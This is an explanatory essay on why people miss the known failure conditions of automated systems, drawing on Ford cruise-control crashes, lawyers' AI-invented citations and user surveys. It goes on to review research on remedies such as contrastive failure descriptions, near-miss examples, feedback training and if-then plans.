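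Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles. Ford chose this design because sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and braking hard for nothing is also dangerous. "Stationary" here covers only vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving. The failure condition therefore depends partly on something the driver can't see. She can tell that a car has stopped, but not whether the sensors detected it while it was still moving.

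Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that needs high confidence from the radar and camera together before it acts. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to respond to a stationary car in conditions like these, at night and at high speed.

Owners could not have learned all this from the manual. In it, Ford warned about "vehicles at night without tail lights" but did not mention the 65 mph limit or warn specifically about stationary vehicles. According to the manual, emergency braking can detect both moving and stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum. Someone who had memorized the manual could reasonably have concluded that stopped cars were not a weakness.

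The crashes are therefore poor examples of people missing a failure condition they knew. The NTSB attributed them mainly to the drivers' inattention and overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, the likely distraction was the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, may have been further impaired by cannabis, and was probably using a phone. Ford also cited the alcohol in a statement that Shepardson reported for Reuters. A driver who isn't looking at the road can't judge whether the system will ignore the car ahead, although a driver who kept that limit in mind might not have looked away.

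Crash reports also leave out drivers who noticed a problem and took over in time, and the count of crashes is probably incomplete. The NTSB found that the data Ford's cars transmit don't include direct signs of a crash, such as whether an airbag opened, and that manufacturers differ in how many incidents they report.

Counting takeovers wouldn't show how often drivers see failures coming, because the count would also include accidental takeovers. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a Tesla user describes how hard it can be to move the wheel to prove that their hands are on it without accidentally switching off Autopilot.

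Investigators also cannot recover what a driver was thinking. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. As Condon reports, the driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, but the NTSB concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Investigators could use the car's data to correct his account of what he did, but no sensor records what a driver believed the system would do.

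### Which tools and uses does the warning cover?

Lawyers have received clearer warnings than the Ford drivers. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 100 orders on AI from US judges, and an opinion in which the American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify everything an AI produces. Yet by April 2026 one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified invented citations. The incidents involved 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges.

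Many of these cases may simply be failures to check. If a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, remembers that it may invent them, and files the brief without looking them up, they have recognised the risk and ignored it. A lawyer fails to recognise the risk when they know the warning but don't think it covers this tool or this use.

Jeff Hancock, the misinformation expert with the "[cite]" notes, is an example, though he was a witness, not a lawyer. He said he had asked for help with drafting, not references.

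Lawyers ask for similar help. Cheong and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work or have worked in public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. One of them recommended running a finished motion or brief through ChatGPT with a request to edit it "for clarity and concision". Nothing in that request would remind a lawyer that the model can invent citations. She may already have checked every citation in her draft and reasonably think that job is done. But the model returns a new version of the whole text and may have changed a quotation or added a case, so she needs to check the citations again.

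The same applies to letters. One defender described using ChatGPT to turn a dense explanation of grand jury procedure into a simple message that the client may testify but the lawyers advise against it. If the simplified letter left out that advice, a lawyer who remembered only that chatbots invent cases would have no reason to look for a problem, because the letter would contain no citations.

A lawyer may also think the warning doesn't cover specialised tools. One interviewee's office told its lawyers to avoid AI outside Lexis and Westlaw, the two main legal research services. Cheong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which these services' AI tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. All these products have changed since, but the specialised tools in that study still made 40% to 80% as many errors as the general chatbot, so a rule that separates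 them from other AI could mislead lawyers about the risk.

An office may also approve a tool for reasons other than accuracy. Confidentiality was the interviewees' main concern, and several wanted tools that keep client data inside a closed system. A lawyer could easily take "approved" to mean "reliable" when the office had only established that the tool was private, and a closed version of ChatGPT can still invent cases.

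Court orders to disclose the use of generative AI don't always settle what counts as generative AI. One defender called such orders "vague and unenforceable" because nobody can agree whether the term includes simple automatic corrections. Someone who thinks of an editing tool as a spelling checker may never connect it with warnings about chatbots.

### Real cases cited for things they do not say

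The familiar warning about invented citations also omits a less obvious error. One interviewee said that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis often cite real cases for principles the cases do not support. He gave the example of asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tool might answer that the courts are split and cite a case as accepting the defence under certain conditions, but a lawyer who reads the case will find no such ruling in it.

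Another interviewee had asked about the standard for declaring a mistrial because of conduct after a trial. The AI returned a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial, and the mistrial wasn't at issue. The case contained the right words but didn't address the lawyer's question.

Looking up the citation would not reveal either error, because the case exists. Suppose an AI-assisted brief contains 20 citations, including one to an invented case and three to real cases that don't support the point. A lawyer who looks up all 20 will catch only the invented one. She has remembered the warning that "chatbots invent citations", recognised that it applies and acted on it, but it doesn't cover the other three errors. To find those she has to read the cases, which takes far longer.

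These interviews are useful partly because they include errors that lawyers caught, but they can't show how often lawyers catch such errors. The people who agreed to take part may be unusually careful. All of them stressed the need for human verification, though 59% had not used AI professionally.

### What court records leave out

The tracker's 1,345 incidents are also all cases in which someone failed to remove an invented citation before a court found it. They don't show how often people catch invented citations, because nobody reports the ones lawyers delete from drafts. People would have caught half of the total if they had removed another 1,345 before filing, and 99% if they had removed 133,000. Court records are compatible with either figure. They also omit invented citations that neither the judge nor the other side noticed.

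The totals combine people who know very different amounts about how chatbots fail. People representing themselves are the largest group, and some may never have heard that chatbots invent cases. Anyone who hadn't would have missed the errors because they didn't know about the failure condition, rather than because they had trouble recognising it.

Even a detailed explanation to the court is uncertain evidence. Someone facing a penalty has an incentive to say they didn't realise the warning applied to their tool, since this sounds more forgivable than knowing the risk and not bothering to check. The explanation may be true, but the false citation would look the same either way.

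### Does knowing that AI makes mistakes lead people to check?

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people, chosen to represent the US population, in May 2025. Of these, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does.

Checking was also common, by people's own account. An open question about whether, why and how they check AI output produced 890 usable answers.

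| Answer | Share of the 890 |
|---|---|
| Check at least sometimes | 75% |
| of whom: say they "always" check | 13% |
| Check rarely or never | 24% |
| Compare the output with other sources | 25% |
| Check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 11% |

Each percentage in the table is a share of all 890 respondents, and one person could count towards several rows. The percentages may overstate how much people check, since careful behaviour is easier to report than to keep up. One respondent wrote "I always check if I'm not sure", but then explained that they might not check when they know the subject well.

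Many respondents said they check AI's answers because they know it makes mistakes or have seen it make them. But this awareness is evidently not enough for everyone. Some of those who don't check said that the task was unimportant or that checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. They chose not to make the effort, rather than failing to recognize that the AI might be wrong. Others trusted the AI, including one who checked its answers at first but grew more trusting after using it for a long time, much as drivers became less aware of limits they never encountered.

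People can also know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which answers to check. Those who can't check everything have to choose, and about one respondent in nine chose by whether the output looked wrong. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. A reader has no reason to suspect a made-up case with a plausible name, court and date, or a real case with a misleading summary.

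Some respondents wanted something more specific than a general warning. One asked how often AI is wrong, and another asked which kinds of output are more reliable.

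## What makes failure cases easier to recognise?

Each remedy addresses a particular cause of missed failures, and researchers have tried only some of them on AI failure regions. For example, a clearer description of a failure condition won't help a driver who has forgotten it, and a reminder won't help a doctor who can't see which machine took the image.

| Cause of the miss | Remedy | Evidence so far |
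|---|---|---|
| The description is vague or too broad | Rewrite it with visible features and contrasting cases | Comparisons with known regions, but not of how well people then sort cases |
| The user misjudges how far the description reaches | Near-miss examples | One experiment with a simulated AI, as part of a longer lesson |
| The user matches the case to the wrong description | Practice at sorting cases, with feedback | Experiments that combined practice with other teaching |
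| The condition doesn't come to mind | If-then plans | Many studies of other goals, apparently none of AI failures |
| The AI's errors follow a complicated pattern | A more predictable AI | A game with a simulated AI |
| The user can't see the deciding feature | Supply it as data | Related tasks only |

### Descriptions that contrast a region with its surroundings

A description of an AI's failures is easier to apply if it names things the user can find in the case. Stringham and colleagues also report a better description of a model's failures in abstract algebra than the vague one about "complex mathematical problem-solving". It mentions concepts "such as field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups", which a user can look for in a question. It scored 4 out of 5 as a match for the known group, one point higher than the vague description.

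A description of failure cases that relies on visible features can still cause false alarms if it also fits cases the model gets right. Suppose an image model fails only on apples. A user who has learned that it fails on "fruit" will have a hit rate of 100%, but she will also flag every banana, which the model handles correctly.

Mozannar and colleagues designed their 2023 method to correct such descriptions. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent images or texts so that items with similar meanings have similar numbers. The method works as follows:

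1. Pick 15 random cases from inside the region and five from outside, each with a written caption.
2. Ask a language model for a short description that fits the first group and distinguishes it from the second.
3. Find the case outside the region whose embedding is most similar to that of the description. The description probably covers this case wrongly.
4. Find the case inside the region whose embedding is least similar. The description probably leaves this case out wrongly.
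5. Add both cases to their groups and ask for a new description.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of rounds.

The outside cases should narrow the description and reduce false alarms, while the inside cases should widen it and raise the hit rate.

In one example, the region consists of highways at night with no cars. The captions mention cars only when there are some, so the language model's first description includes the road, the darkness and the weather but not the lack of traffic. The method then finds a case that fits this description but is outside the region, a city street at night with many cars. Two rounds later, the description specifies a "clear and uncongested highway".

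The researchers tested the method on groups of photographs that all contained the same object, and checked how closely the description matched the object's name. For photographs of apples, the version without outside examples produced "fruit", while the version with outside examples and five rounds of rewriting produced "apple". The table gives the average results on four standard measures of how well two texts match, where higher is better.

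| Measure | No outside examples | Outside examples, no rewriting | Five rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 24.3 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Sentence similarity | 65.1 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| ROUGE | 25.6 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 35.6 |
| SPICE | 41.1 | 43.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 |

Outside examples raised all four scores, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points, and the ranges overlap. The evidence for rewriting is even weaker, since five rounds of it lowered two of the scores. Real failure regions are also rarely as simple as "apple". On the traffic-light task, the same method produced the description of street scenes that fitted almost any photograph taken from a car.

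### A simpler method that did better

Stringham and colleagues compared the method of Mozannar and colleagues with direct prompting, in which they gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what the questions had in common. For each known failure pattern, they took the score of the best-matching description, then averaged these scores. Direct prompting did better in five of seven comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The largest gap was on GPT-3.5-turbo's errors in MMLU mathematics, where direct prompting scored 4.47 and the other method scored 2.40.

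The difference between descriptions scoring 3 and 4 matters for teaching. Stringham and colleagues found that those scoring 4 generally had enough detail, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead.

They also adapted a method by Zhong and colleagues that contrasts the questions a model got wrong with those it got right. The adapted version did worse than direct prompting in six of the seven comparisons.

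These results don't show that contrast is a bad idea. Mozannar and colleagues' method has to find a region before describing it, so some of its low scores may come from badly chosen regions. Contrasting wrong answers with right ones also differs from contrasting a region with its surroundings. At an error ratio of 0.5, a region contains two right answers for every wrong one, so comparing wrong answers with right ones puts the same kind of question on both sides.

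A description also helps more when it contrasts the failure region with cases that users could mistake for it. Mozannar and colleagues' method produced the vaguer algebra description, which distinguished the region from "basic arithmetic or non-mathematical scenarios". Hardly anyone would confuse those with abstract algebra. Users would have learned more about where the region ends from a contrast with other advanced mathematics.

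More information about the failures did not reliably help either. When Stringham and colleagues also supplied the failed model's written reasoning, some descriptions got worse because they focused more on the problems' complexity and less on the concepts involved.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest searching for regions and descriptions together, so that the search returns only regions that people can understand. This would probably reduce coverage, because people would get no warning about errors that fit no clear description. Nobody appears to have tested whether people sort new cases more accurately with a contrastive description than with a plain one for the same region.

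### Near misses

A *near miss* closely resembles cases in the region but lies just outside it. Showing it beside a similar case from inside the region draws attention to the feature that separates them. For example, the clerk who mistook a credit note for an invoice could have been shown one of each from the same supplier, identical except for the heading.

The 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, which used short passages and a simulated AI, comes closest to testing this. Each lesson came with two contrasting examples that showed where it stopped applying. One was the least similar case to which the lesson still applied, and the other was a case at the boundary where the opposite advice was right. Participants who saw these pairs were more likely to work out the right lessons than those in the comparison group (p = 0.02).

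The pairs may not be the only cause of the benefit, because participants who saw them also saw words typical of each region and more examples in total, 27 instead of 18. These participants averaged 58.2 on the final test, close to the 57.6 of people who had no teaching. But the untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Near misses also seem better at teaching people where a region ends than at stopping a familiar appearance from misleading them later. If the voting model applied to the clerk gave all five features equal weight, a remembered credit note from today's supplier would lower the invoices' share of the vote only from 92% to 83%. For a larger effect, the pair would have to teach her to look mainly at the heading. A few pairs may not be enough, because in the experiments with abstract shapes, irrelevant resemblance still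 affected people who knew the rule and got feedback after every answer.

### Practice and feedback

People who match cases to the wrong description may not discover the mistake on their own. Practice with feedback could reveal it, but the onboarding experiments combined practice with other teaching, so its separate effect is unclear. In the 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues, for instance, participants repeated every lesson they had answered wrongly, but no group took the same lessons without feedback.

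Clearer evidence comes from a different task, telling AI-written texts from human ones. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Several people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they kept using a bad strategy, but nobody with feedback was. Someone who treats moral questions as sociology could likewise keep making that mistake until a trainer corrects her.

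Feedback on failure regions should include whether the case belongs to the region, as well as whether the AI was right. If the AI is wrong on 60% of cases in a region, it will still be right on 40% of the cases a trainee correctly places there. She might take each success as evidence that she had misjudged the case.

The mix of practice cases also matters. If half of them come from the region where the AI fails, but only 1% of cases at work do, trainees may learn to flag cases too readily and raise many false alarms.

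Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included a condition with feedback, in which people learned the right answer after each case. In studies that also explained the AI's answers, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone with feedback (g = 0.30, though the interval included zero) and worse without it (g = −0.31). None varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

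Berger and colleagues also cite a 2025 trial by Tobias Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses to people improved their performance with it on a dynamic control task. This intervention is closer to teaching people descriptions of the AI's failures, but they may have performed better without recognising more failure cases.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people saw the right answers, they adjusted their reliance on a language model according to its overall accuracy. At work, this feedback is often unavailable. The paper notes that the consequences of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear, and that some historical or political questions never get a decisive answer. Training before use avoids this problem because the trainer can choose cases with known answers.

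### Warnings that name no region

Other recent trials have tried to make people more careful in general. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes one with 450 participants, in which a cash bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected faulty AI advice from 20% to 42%. The experiment did not separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback.

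*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on people who classified images of invented tissue samples. The AI made systematic errors, which were false positives for some participants and false negatives for others. Participants followed fewer of its wrong suggestions if they had read how often it was wrong rather than how often it was right. A general warning about AI errors also gave some protection against picking up the AI's bias.

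In the last experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked alone. The warning did not say which type of error to expect. Adding that information would have directly tested whether describing the failure works better than advising general caution.

General caution can also lead people to reject good advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that people relied too much on an AI less often when its advice was delayed and shown selectively, but they also disregarded correct advice more often.

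### If-then plans

People who know a failure condition but don't think of it at the right moment need a better cue. An *implementation intention*, or if-then plan, ties an action to a specific situation: "If I ask the chatbot about a dose, then I will look it up in the drug guide." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found that such plans helped people achieve their goals, with an average effect of d = 0.65. A 2024 analysis of 642 tests found a smaller average of 0.36, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*.

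If results follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.65 means that a randomly chosen person with a plan does better than one without a plan 68% of the time. An effect of 0.36 means 60%, and no effect would mean 50%. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated and rehearsed them.

No published trial appears to have tested these if-then plans on AI failure conditions. They are most likely to help if the "if" part names something the user will notice anyway. The nurse, for example, would notice a dose much more easily than a change in guidance. A plan that starts "If the guidance changed after training ended" would not help her, because nothing in her question makes her think about dates.

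The easier cue brings more false alarms. Suppose the guidance has changed for five of every 100 doses she asks about. Her plan catches all five, but she also looks up the other 95. The extra checking may be worthwhile for children's medicines but not for recipes.

The clerk could tie her plan to an action instead: "If I am about to press 'approve', then I will read the heading." This would make her look at the right feature on every document. She could still misread a heading because she expects the word "invoice", and no plan can settle whether a borderline question counts as complex.

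### Choosing an AI with more predictable errors

An organisation can choose an AI whose failures are easier to learn instead of training the user. In the assembly-line game, players did better when the AI's failures were limited to one combination of features than when they covered two.

An AI with more predictable errors may be less accurate. Suppose one AI is right on 95% of cases and its errors follow no pattern. Another is right on 90%, but all its errors fall in one region, where it is always wrong. The table applies the game's payoffs to 1,000 cases.

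| AI and user | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| 95% accurate, user accepts everything | $30.00 |
| 90% accurate, user accepts everything | $20.00 |
| 90% accurate, hit rate 70%, false alarm rate 10% | $27.60 |
| 90% accurate, hit rate 90%, false alarm rate 5% | $32.60 |
| 90% accurate, perfect recognition | $36.00 |

The less accurate AI is the better choice only for users who are good at recognising its failures. A user with a 90% hit rate does better with it as long as her false alarm rate stays below about 12%.

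Counting failure patterns is a poor way to compare models, because a model with fewer teachable patterns may have a larger share of errors that fit none of them. On the same school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found only one pattern worth teaching for GPT-4o and five for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o's users would have less to learn, but GPT-3.5-turbo's five patterns covered 37.6% of its errors, more than three times the share covered by GPT-4o's one pattern.

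The *PredictaBoard* benchmark (2025) evaluates a language model together with an *assessor*, a program that predicts, before the model sees a question, whether it will answer correctly. Developers can improve the result with a better assessor, a more predictable model or both. But errors that a program can predict may still look random to a person, because the program may use features that people can't see.

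### Supplying the missing feature

When users can't see what determines an error, the most direct remedy is to show them. In the machine B example, the machine's name would work best next to the AI's prediction, which the user reads anyway, rather than in a corner of the image. A medical chatbot could likewise show its training cutoff date beside the date of the latest guidance, if the hospital's software can look up the guidance date.

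The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Berger and colleagues could follow people's choices from case to case in three of the studies they re-analysed. When people had informative signals, they learned to rely on an AI that outperformed them, but otherwise they did not.

An AI's confidence can help people recognise its failures, and people can learn how far to trust that confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) modelled how people changed their trust in an AI as they saw whether its answers were right. When the AI was overconfident, their general trust changed more after a wrong answer (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a right one (0.29). This makes sense because confident mistakes are the best evidence of overconfidence.

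Inaccurate information may be much less useful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people practised predicting an AI's decisions from explanations of its behaviour, with feedback after each of 20 attempts. When the explanations were fully correct, average accuracy was reliably above chance by the seventh attempt. In groups whose explanations were 85%, 70% or 55% correct, it was never reliably above chance during practice. Participants were predicting the AI's decisions rather than its errors, but hospital staff could have similar trouble learning to spot errors if the display sometimes showed the wrong machine's name.

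Some hidden features cannot be shown to users because nobody has identified them, such as the patterns that reveal patients' race in X-rays. If software can read a feature, it can often also check whether a case meets the failure condition and show a warning on that case. Users then don't have to judge this themselves, although such warnings had mixed results in the experiments described earlier.
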